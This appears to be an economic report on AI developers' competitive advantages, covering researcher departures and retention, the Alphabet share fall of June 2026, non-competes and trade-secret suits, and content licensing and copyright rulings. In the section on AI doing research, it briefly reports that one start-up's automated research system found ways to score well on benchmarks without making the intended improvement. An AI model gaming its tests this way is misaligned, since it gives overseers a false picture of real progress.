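Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a year until someone releases an equally good model for free. If that takes 93 days, the developer earns about $255 million extra, before paying staff and data suppliers. That is very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. To keep earning the extra money, the developer has to release another model before the first one loses its lead, so it needs a steady supply of improvements more than a valuable archive of data.

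If user data were giving leaders an ever-larger advantage, their rivals should be falling further behind. On Epoch AI's measure, the lag has grown a little, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that opens and closes in cycles as rivals replicate each advance. Neither pattern suggests that a leader is pulling far ahead of its rivals.

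But the lag doesn't measure the effect of data alone. Developers of open models usually have less computing power, which lengthens the lag, but they can shorten it by learning from closed models, a practice called distillation. Usage data could be helping the leaders a good deal while distillation offsets much of the gain. A company's resources also don't predict its position very well. Amazon has far more money, computing power and private data than Moonshot, the Chinese start-up behind Kimi, but Raschka found that Amazon's best open model was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's.

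## Whether companies can keep their researchers and what they know

Moonshot's researchers may be one reason its open models are ahead of Amazon's. One of them, Cheng Ye'an, had been a core contributor to the models of a competitor, Zhipu. An industry source in the 36Kr article on 华尔街见闻 says Cheng joined Moonshot in 2026 and worked mainly on training its K3 model to write code as an agent, which is one of Zhipu's strengths. A move like that can help a rival catch up sooner, and a company that pays its researchers more to stay keeps less of the gain from their work.

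### Who leaves Google DeepMind, and where they go

Zeki Data, a British data company, tried to count these moves by tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reports the results in the Fortune article *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Period | People joining for each one who left |
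|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

The other companies' ratios are for 2025, so they may have changed since. The ratio also depends on how many people a company hires as well as how many leave. A company that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and 2 if it hires 200, so DeepMind's ratio could have fallen a long way just because it hired fewer people.

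Growth rates help to separate retention from hiring. Zeki found that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Combined with the ratios for 2025, this suggests that each year Anthropic loses about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start, and OpenAI about 21. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but Anthropic does seem to be unusually good at keeping its people, in addition to hiring a lot of them. This calculation doesn't work for DeepMind because its ratio changed too much over the period.

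Because Zeki relies on public information, it may undercount the people in these roles. The ratios would still be right if Zeki missed arrivals and departures equally often, but they would be wrong if, for example, people promptly announced joining DeepMind but kept quiet about leaving. Zeki also left out managers and executives, so it may have missed some of the most senior departures.

A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the study joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. In total, three in five took what they knew to one of these three direct competitors.

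If two people join DeepMind for each one who leaves, it gains specialists in language models and related systems, although Nolan reports a net loss. Nolan's reason is that these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but 100 departures would then take away about 19 of them and 200 arrivals would bring in about 31. They would be a smaller part of DeepMind's staff than before and might be less experienced.

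DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a protein from its genetic sequence. The paper describing it names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects during the preceding year. So a company can also lose some of what a team could do together by reassigning its members, even if nobody resigns.

### How know-how moves between companies

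In Peteraf's account, an employer can keep part of the gain from a brilliant scientist who is worth more with his present team than anywhere else. The employer loses this advantage if the team leaves with him. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed John Jumper from DeepMind to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can attract others, and that a major departure can lead to more.

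Some companies try to break up a rival's team. An employee of a large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company had identified the ten most important people at a competitor and approached each of them. It encouraged those who didn't want to change employers to found a start-up and offered to help them find investors, since their leaving would weaken the competitor either way.

Knowledge can also leak before anyone changes jobs. According to 36Kr, some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, and interviews have become the most common way for technical details to get out. A company could therefore learn from people it never hires.

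36Kr's best example of a hire who brought know-how with him is Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. 36Kr credits him with rapid progress that laid the foundation for Seedance, ByteDance's video model. ByteDance also had money and computing power, so he can't have been the only reason the model succeeded.

Economists have begun to study such moves on a larger scale. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses about 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023, and links two companies if one hired at least one AI specialist from the other within five years. Such a link shows only that knowledge could have moved between them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports that a company's economic exposure to AI depends partly on its position in the network of job moves. Most earlier research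 treated AI skill as something each company builds up internally.

If that is right, departures also bring the industry some benefit. 36Kr compares a training recipe to a restaurant's. Once a star chef moves, no restaurant stays ahead for long, but there are more good restaurants. This helps customers but hurts a company that was relying on its recipe to keep its lead.

### The day Alphabet lost $225 billion

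In June 2026 share prices seemed to reflect the departures of two researchers. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, and Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back less than two years earlier. Then John Jumper, one of the winners of the 2024 chemistry Nobel for his work on AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic.

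Shazeer almost certainly announced his move on Wednesday 17 June, although reports give dates from 16 to 18 June. The 17 June date comes from a Reuters report published at the time, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026). The copy of his post in Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) is dated 18 June, which would be consistent with an evening post in the United States displayed in a later time zone. Jumper announced his move on Friday 19 June, according to Quartz. US markets were closed that day for a public holiday, so investors could not react to his news until Monday 22 June.

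Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.08% that Monday to close at $348.78, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers*, puts the loss in market value at $225 billion, the company's largest one-day loss in dollars to that point.

Alphabet's loss in market value at the close was $225 billion, and higher figures probably come from earlier in the day. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) shows the shares down 6.47% at 11:35 a.m., which would be a loss of about $286 billion. Outlook Business' *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* gives $270 billion but dates the fall to 19 June, when the shares were not trading.

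How much of this was due to the departures? Economists would try to answer with an event study, which compares a share's movement with what one would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much it usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Researchers estimate both from earlier months. A simple version sets α to zero and β to one, and just subtracts the movement of something comparable. The answer depends heavily on what one subtracts:

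| Comparison on 22 June | Its change | Alphabet's extra fall | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −0.4% | 4.7% | $209 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite index | −1.3% | 3.8% | $167 billion |
| Average of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | −3.4% | 1.7% | $74 billion |

The other big technology companies are probably the best comparison. An investment director quoted in Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech* (2026) said the group's shares tend to move together from day to day, and investors had begun to question how much all of them were spending on data centres. But subtracting their fall from Alphabet's could hide part of the departures' effect. If the departures convinced investors that OpenAI and Anthropic were pulling ahead, shares in Microsoft and Meta might have fallen too.

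Alphabet also had losses that the others did not share. SpaceX's shares fell by $30.40 that day, and Reuters' *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026) reports that Alphabet held 551.2 million of them at the end of June. If it held as many on the 22nd, its stake lost about $16.8 billion in value, which reduces the unexplained $74 billion to about $57 billion.

Other bad news may explain some of the rest of the fall in Alphabet's shares. A California court had denied Google and YouTube a new trial in a case about platforms addictive to young users, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026). Quartz points to an interview the day before in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was increasingly a commodity.

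An event study also has to account for ordinary daily swings in the share price. If Alphabet often does 1.5% better or worse than its peers on a day without news, a 1.7% gap on one day is weak evidence that a departure moved the price. Researchers usually average over many similar events to reduce this noise, but two departures in one week are too few for that.

The previous session offers a cleaner test, because only Shazeer's news was out. Alphabet's shares were up 1.29% on the afternoon of 18 June, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for that day, and the closing prices imply a gain of about 1.5%. That was in line with the market, since the S&P 500 rose 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.9%, as reported in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/18/2026* (2026). So investors hardly reacted to losing a leader of Gemini. (Alphabet had fallen sharply on the 17th, so this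 does depend on Shazeer having posted after the market closed.)

Perhaps the second departure made the first look like part of a pattern, but it seems at least as likely that most of Monday's fall had other causes. Jumper's best-known work was on proteins, which matters much less to Alphabet's current profits than Gemini does.

Even a perfect event study would measure the value of the news, not the value of the two men's work. Investors may have taken the departures as a sign that well-informed people thought Google was falling behind. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, Kahn (2026), who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that Jumper would have left unless he thought Anthropic offered a better scientific opportunity. The investment site Motley Fool, quoted by Kim, considers higher pay a plausible explanation and warns against inferring a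 wider decline.

Morningstar's analysts thought the sell-off was a chance to buy. In *Alphabet*, they kept their fair value estimate at $433 a share, about a quarter above Monday's close, and still rated the company's moat as wide. They argued that Alphabet's chips, data centres, cloud business, Search and YouTube would remain valuable without Jumper and Shazeer. Alphabet also sells computing power to Anthropic, so it can earn money from its competitor's success.

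This is a good argument about Alphabet's profits, but it is less relevant to whether Gemini will be the best model. Kahn suggests that Google may be able to rely on distribution as long as it roughly keeps up with its rivals. He adds that a company content just to keep up will have trouble attracting and keeping the best researchers.

### What it costs to hold on to people

Companies mostly keep researchers with shares that vest, meaning the employee receives them over several years and loses the rest by leaving. If a researcher has a $40 million award that vests evenly over four years and she leaves after one, she gives up $30 million. A rival has to offer that much just to compensate her, though a rich company may still pay it.

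Google has given some DeepMind researchers awards that vest faster, according to Kahn. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive at first but holds people for less time. A researcher whose $40 million vested over two years could then leave without giving up any of it. Shares in a company about to list can also be worth more to a researcher than the same value of Alphabet shares, if she expects the price to rise a lot. DeepMind staff told Nolan that this was one of the attractions of OpenAI and Anthropic.

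In China, ByteDance has increased its bonus budget by 35%, raised its pay ceilings and set a price at which it will buy back shares in its Doubao business. 36Kr suggests that ByteDance took these measures because its model team, Seed, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in a year. An investor told 36Kr that such awards can keep people whom a competitor might hire, but not those who really want to start a company.

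ByteDance also prepares for people to leave. An employee said that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, more than the work requires, so that one can take over if a rival hires the entire other team. This protects the company's projects, but the extra team is expensive, and the rival can still learn the company's methods from the people it hires.

A notice period delays a researcher's departure. During it, the employer can put her on "garden leave", paying her salary while she does no work and learns nothing new about the company's plans. Notice periods are common in Britain, but most American employees can leave at once unless their contract requires notice.

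A non-compete agreement goes further and bars someone from joining a rival for a time after leaving. Whether it has any force depends on where she works:

| Place | Rule on non-competes for employees |
|---|---|
| California | Void, with narrow exceptions, even if the employee signed elsewhere |
| Other US states | Rules vary, after a court blocked a national ban in 2024 |
| England | Courts may enforce one that is no wider than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest |
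| China | Up to two years for senior and technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, with monthly compensation from the employer |

The differences matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, while DeepMind is based in London. A researcher can leave one of the San Francisco companies and start at the other within days, but DeepMind may be able to keep a researcher in Britain from joining a competitor for months.

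Delaying a researcher's move to a competitor helps her former employer a good deal when knowledge goes out of date quickly. If details of a training recipe lose half their value every six months, they are worth only a quarter as much after she has waited a year. Her judgement about which ideas will work probably lasts much longer. The former employer may have to pay her for the year without getting any work from her, and strict terms can put off people it wants to hire.

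### Why lawsuits rarely help

A company can also sue if someone takes its trade secrets. It has to show that it had valuable information, took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and lost it through someone's improper conduct. Suing a departing employee is fairly simple if he copied files, but it is much harder to win against his new employer, which may not have known about the copying.

xAI tried this against OpenAI and failed twice. Judge Rita Lin dismissed its case on 24 February 2026 but let it try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" and not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports.

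On 15 June Judge Lin dismissed the revised complaint for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Lin noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, Konduparty (2026) reports, and OpenAI said that Li had never worked for it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire to discuss past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

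If 36Kr is right that most technical details leak in interviews, Lin's ruling leaves companies with little protection against the most common kind of leak, because she considered such conversations a normal part of hiring. But the ruling came from one trial court and addressed only what xAI alleged. Another company might do better if it had evidence that a rival had asked for specific secrets.

Li is in a more difficult position, because xAI has sued him separately and in February he was also under criminal investigation. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, quoted on the website of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explained that anything he says in the civil case could help prosecutors, but if he stays silent, xAI could ask the court to hold that against him. Such a case may do more to discourage other engineers from copying files than to compensate xAI.

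### What happens when researchers can't publish

A developer can try to keep its methods secret by limiting what its staff publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If open models catch up in about three to six months, a six-month embargo may cover most of a developer's lead over them.

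Stopping researchers from publishing may also make them harder to hire away. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar authors whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Employers therefore seem to use publications to decide whom to hire, and researchers who can't publish are less visible to rival companies.

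If a company takes away something that helps its researchers' careers, they may want higher pay or leave. Zeki found that DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell around the time it tightened its rules. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

The timing of the departures is weak evidence that DeepMind's publishing embargo caused them, since Meta was making huge offers in the same period. Many of the researchers also went to other frontier developers, which keep much of their best work private too. The embargo can't have been the only reason those researchers left, though it may have removed one reason to stay at DeepMind.

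### When AI does the research

All these measures assume that researchers will stay scarce. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported evidence to the contrary in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). On its newer, harder tasks, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in another year. On coding and optimisation, the models already usually match or outperform the people METR tested.

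Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants AI to build its own successors, has reported similar progress. According to Kahn, its system proposed ideas for improving AI training, designed and ran experiments to test them, and kept what worked. It set records on all three benchmarks it tried, and on one it cut processing time by 18% across 235 tasks. The company said the system does best when a goal is well defined and quick to measure. The system also tended to find ways to score well without making the intended improvement, so people had to change the tests.

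Whether this makes researchers less valuable depends on which part of the work AI takes over. Suppose 12% of the ideas a research leader picks work, compared with 10% for her replacement. She adds two successes a year if her team can test 100 ideas, and 20 if AI agents let it test 1,000. The engineers who used to run the experiments now compete with the agents, so their pay may well fall.

Two things limit this effect. Experiments need chips as well as labour, so if the company has enough computing power for only 300 experiments, the leader adds six successes instead of 20. And once AI can pick ideas as well as she can, she adds none, however many experiments the company runs. Her value could therefore rise for some time and then drop quickly.

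The market still seems to be in the first stage. Axios observes that AI companies place extraordinary value on the few people who can direct research, even as they race to automate it. In China, the recruiter Allen has seen top pay rise while average candidates lose bargaining power, as we would expect from the example. But overall demand shows no sign of falling yet. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022, though that average includes years when the models were much weaker.

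Automation could also reduce how much knowledge a company loses when a researcher leaves. Researchers remember many failed experiments that nobody wrote down. AI agents can record every idea they try and every result, and the record stays on the company's servers. Some tacit knowledge then becomes proprietary data that new researchers and models can learn from.

Meta tried to collect this kind of data from people by recording the keystrokes and mouse movements of its US employees to help train its models, Kahn reports. Staff objected on privacy grounds. A security lapse later exposed private conversations and performance information to workers across the company, and Meta paused the programme. Recording researchers this closely may give them another reason to leave.

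A complete record also brings a new risk, because someone who copies it takes everything in it, not just what a departing researcher would remember.

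## What AI companies pay for existing content

Few companies have all the data they want for training a model. Much of the rest is in books, newspapers, photographs and recordings that belong to other people. The price of this material affects how much of the gain from data an AI company keeps, and the contract terms determine whether its rivals can get the same material.

### How licences work

A licence lets a company use content that someone else continues to own. Some licences charge per item. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the publisher HarperCollins $5,000 for each non-fiction title it used for training, with half going to the author. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas used announcements, company filings and press reports to compile this and other deals from 2020 to 2025. They find per-item fees where the items are clearly separate and similar in value, and where a publisher or platform can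 negotiate for many creators at once.

Large buyers more often pay a fixed fee to use a whole archive for a set period. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, for example, receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, plus a variable amount.

Other buyers pay for a feed, which keeps delivering new material. Google pays Reddit for ongoing access to its users' posts, and Peterson (2026) reports in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* that the news publisher Axios is preparing its own feeds. A feed puts the seller in a stronger position than an archive does, because a developer that stops paying gets no more new material, though it may keep a model that has already learned from an archive.

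Developers sometimes pay partly in credits for their own models, as OpenAI does with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal. Suppose a deal includes $10 million of credits, and running the models that the publisher uses costs the developer $4 million. The credits then cover $10 million of the deal's price but cost the developer $4 million. The publisher may also value them at less than $10 million if it would never have bought that much. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that credits tie the publisher to the developer, because switching gets harder once the publisher has built the models into its own systems.

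A newer kind of licence pays publishers according to use. Yahoo was the first company to join one such collective scheme, in November 2026. According to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), a publisher's payment depends on how much of its content an AI product uses, how the product uses it, and whether it credits the publisher. For instance, content used only to check a fact might earn less.

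### What the money buys

The price of a licence usually covers more than training. It can also cover the right to quote or summarise articles in a chatbot's answers, access to new articles as they appear, and protection from a lawsuit. Amazon's deal with The New York Times covers training and summaries by its Alexa assistant, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give a single price for the two. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that price is for training.

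Training seems to be a shrinking part of content licensing deals. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 of these deals, explains why in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). One likely reason is that developers have already trained on much of the public web. They also hope that US courts will treat training as fair use, which is copying that the law allows without permission.

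Anthropic relied on fair use for years while competitors bought licences, but in November 2026 it signed its first paid deal with a news publisher, the Associated Press. In *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, Ehsan (2026) connects the change to election night. A model that finished training months earlier can't report the winner without a live source, however many old articles it was trained on.

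Some deals also settle lawsuits. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) lists a June 2026 commercial agreement that settled the Brazilian newspaper Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ending the case would have been worth something to OpenAI even if Folha's articles did nothing to improve its models.

The Media Copilot points out that these licences leave the AI company in charge of the chatbot and its users. So the AI company gets the usage data when a reader asks the chatbot about the news, though the publisher may get a fee.

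### What the best-known deals cost

The prices in this table come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

| Seller and buyer | What the buyer gets | Reported price and term | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | Articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times and other papers | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | Yes |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | Users' posts, for search and training | About $60 million a year | No |
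| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | News, recipes and sport, for summaries and training | $20–25 million a year | None reported |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft (2024) | Non-fiction books, for training | $5,000 a title | No |
| Wiley with Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity (2024) | Scientific texts | $23 million, for a limited term | No |
| Shutterstock with Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple (2021–2024) | Stock images, video and their descriptions | $25–30 million per deal, for several years | No |
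| Freepik and unnamed AI companies (2024) | About 200 million stock images | About $6 million | No |

Most of these figures are press estimates, but Wiley's $23 million comes from a company filing. It's unclear whether that amount covers all three buyers. Some other entries in the collection aren't deal prices. For example, the $180 million listed for Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, is the company's yearly revenue.

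Even the biggest of these fees are small compared with other AI spending. The News Corp deal averages about $50 million a year. With the yearly fees paid to Reddit, The New York Times and Dotdash Meredith, the total is roughly $150 million, divided among three buyers. Anthropic alone spent about that much on compute every three days in the first half of 2026.

Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, told AdNews that the News Corp deal is an exception (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026). He thinks it was good business for News Corp, but that other publishers are wrong to treat it as a baseline. Developers have more reason to pay a big publisher because big publishers can afford a long lawsuit.

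Even so, AI companies have continued to sign new deals. Davies reported in November that Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, had become the latest big publisher to sign a multi-year licence with Meta (*Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026).

The people who made the content often get none of this money. Only seven of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators. Reddit's users receive nothing from the Google deal, but journalists at Le Monde get a quarter of its AI licensing revenue because their union had enough bargaining power to demand it. AI researchers have more individual leverage because each can threaten to leave, while one Reddit user who stops posting makes no difference to Google.

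### Why unit prices mislead

Some of the deals can be converted to a price per item:

| Content | Price per item |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction book | $5,000 |
| Stock image | 2 to 4 cents |
| Song from an independent label | €0.30 to €2 |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute |

A book costs more than 100,000 times as much as an image here, but that is weak evidence of which is better for training, partly because they differ so much in size. A book of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, so Microsoft pays HarperCollins almost 4 cents a token. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens that Olmo 3 used in pre-training would have cost about $228 billion, which no developer could afford. The price of a book is what a developer will pay for a limited amount of carefully edited text, so it can't be a guide to the value of text in bulk.

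Prices for the same kind of content are also hard to compare. At Freepik's average price of 3 cents per image, the money paid in one of Shutterstock's deals would buy 800 million to a billion images. Either Shutterstock charges more per image or much of the money is for video, which costs far more per file. Shutterstock's buyers may also be paying for new images over several years, whereas a per-image price seems to cover a one-off purchase.

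Average prices also don't show how much the value of individual items varies. A developer that has billions of pictures gains almost nothing from another photo of a sunset, but it might pay a lot for clear photos of a rare skin disease. If it has to license a whole collection to get them, the average price per image might be a few cents, even though nearly all the value is in a few hundred images.

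### What a developer can do instead of paying

A developer won't pay more for a licence than it would lose by going without one. If it can already get hold of the content, the most it should pay is roughly

highest price = value of access and display + (chance of losing in court × damages) + legal costs

Suppose live access to a newspaper and the right to quote it are worth $10 million to a developer. It thinks it has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit over past and future training, which would cost it $50 million, and fighting the case would cost $5 million. The licence is then worth up to $25 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

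The formula leaves out the articles' value for training because the developer can train on them with or without a licence. If the courts rule definitively that training is lawful, the highest price drops to $10 million. If they rule that training requires permission, the developer would pay up to $10 million plus whatever the articles add to the model, because it would otherwise have to leave them out. One newspaper among thousands of sources may add very little.

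In a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic says it had no particular need for their song lyrics. That is a good argument for paying a low price, but the publishers replied that it also defeats Anthropic's fair-use defence, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

The judge's comments make the outcome hard to predict. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that in October she seemed open to the idea that AI-written "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use. At another hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

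### The rulings on books

US judges weigh four factors when they decide whether copying is fair use. They ask what the copying was for, especially whether it was "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose. They also consider what kind of work the defendant copied, how much of it was taken, and whether the copying harmed the market for the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a permanent "central library" was not. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. Under his ruling, a company could buy a second-hand copy for perhaps $15 and scan it, instead of paying a publisher $5,000 for a licence.

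In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but much more reluctantly. He thought that AI could flood the market with competing books and so reduce human authors' sales, which is known as market dilution. The authors who sued lost because they had not produced enough evidence of this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both decisions depended on the facts of each case. Neither decision binds other judges.

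That uncertainty is one reason a developer might still pay for a licence. The HarperCollins deal also came before Alsup's ruling, when the risk looked greater.

### What the $1.5 billion settlement paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated books. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion instead, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. AP (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The payment comes to about $3,100 a book, or $2,900 after the $101 million the judge awarded to the authors' lawyers.

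Anthropic paid the settlement because it had copied and kept pirated books. Alsup had already decided that the training was lawful, and the settlement gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that it even required Anthropic to delete data. The amount is therefore not the going rate for training on a book, although people sometimes treat it that way, partly because it is fairly close to HarperCollins' $5,000.

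The amount also depends more on the law on damages than on the books' value to Claude. US law usually sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work, and a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The $3,000 is therefore four times the usual minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Some authors thought the settlement too small, but the judge said they were unrealistic about the risks of a trial. Others opted out and are suing Anthropic separately.

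The settlement shows how expensive it can be to get content the wrong way. Buying second-hand copies of all 482,000 books at $15 each would have cost Anthropic about $7 million, plus scanning.

### When the data's owner is a competitor

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training took a stricter view, in a case between two legal research companies. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo paired a question, often based on a Westlaw headnote, with several passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant".

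In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit ruled on 29 September 2026 that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's copying was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had set out to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, only passages from public court opinions. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but reasoned that both companies were ultimately helping people find relevant law. ROSS used the headnotes because they were quicker than writing its own questions from the about ten million court opinions it had, but the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

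The decision may not affect chatbots much. ROSS's system wrote no text of its own, and the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The appeals court covers only a few eastern states and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the big AI cases are in New York and California. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in pending cases almost immediately.

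The ruling matters a good deal to application companies, though. Many of them want to take customers from an established company, whose own records may be the most useful training data. The ruling suggests they can't just copy those records, even in small amounts. Thomson Reuters has used its headnotes to train an AI search tool. ROSS closed in 2021, five years before the appeal ended, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. An established company can therefore benefit from its copyright long before a court rules on its claim.

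### The case that could reset prices

The biggest pending case combines lawsuits by The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. In early November, the two sides were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. At $750 a work, losing could cost OpenAI and Microsoft $8.1 billion, though the court might not count every article separately.

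The US Justice Department has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer questions is fair use, PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports. Retrieval may be the more valuable part of the dispute, since publishers increasingly sell the right to retrieve their articles.

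If publishers can sell training rights, a developer that trains without paying has arguably cost them a sale. On this view, each new licence makes the next lawsuit a little stronger. The trial judge in the ROSS case accepted something like the lost-sale argument in 2025, when he counted harm to Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for training (summarised in Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025).

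The law professor Matthew Sag disagrees. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that copyright owners can't control the market for transformative uses. He adds that licences that grant access or avoid litigation don't prove that a broader market exists, and that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. The $228 billion estimate for Olmo 3's training text gives some support to his point about scale. It's less relevant to a few hundred large publishers, whose content developers already license.

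If the publishers win, leading developers would have to pay more, but they might also face less competition. OpenAI or Google could afford licences from every major publisher, while a start-up might not be able to afford even one at News Corp's price. Smaller companies could still use free datasets, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think help keep prices down.

### What exclusivity would cost

A licence that anyone can buy may improve a developer's model without putting it ahead of rivals who buy the same licence. To gain an advantage over them, the developer needs exclusive rights, which are rare. The collection by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas contains 19 content licences, excluding company purchases, free datasets, commissioned work and the Anthropic settlement. It marks only one, between News Corp and OpenAI, as exclusive.

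Exclusivity may well have raised the price of OpenAI's deal with News Corp, but one example can't show by how much. News Corp also owns some of the world's best-known newspapers, which could have raised the price too, and part of the payment was in credits. It's unclear whether the exclusivity makes OpenAI the only company allowed to train on the articles, or only the one company allowed to use them in some particular way.

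Shutterstock licensed its library to four big companies for $25 million to $30 million each. If one of them had wanted the library to itself, it would have had to make up for the other three sales, so exclusivity would have cost about four times as much, or $100 million to $120 million. Its rivals could still have gone to Freepik, which licensed some 200 million images for about $6 million.

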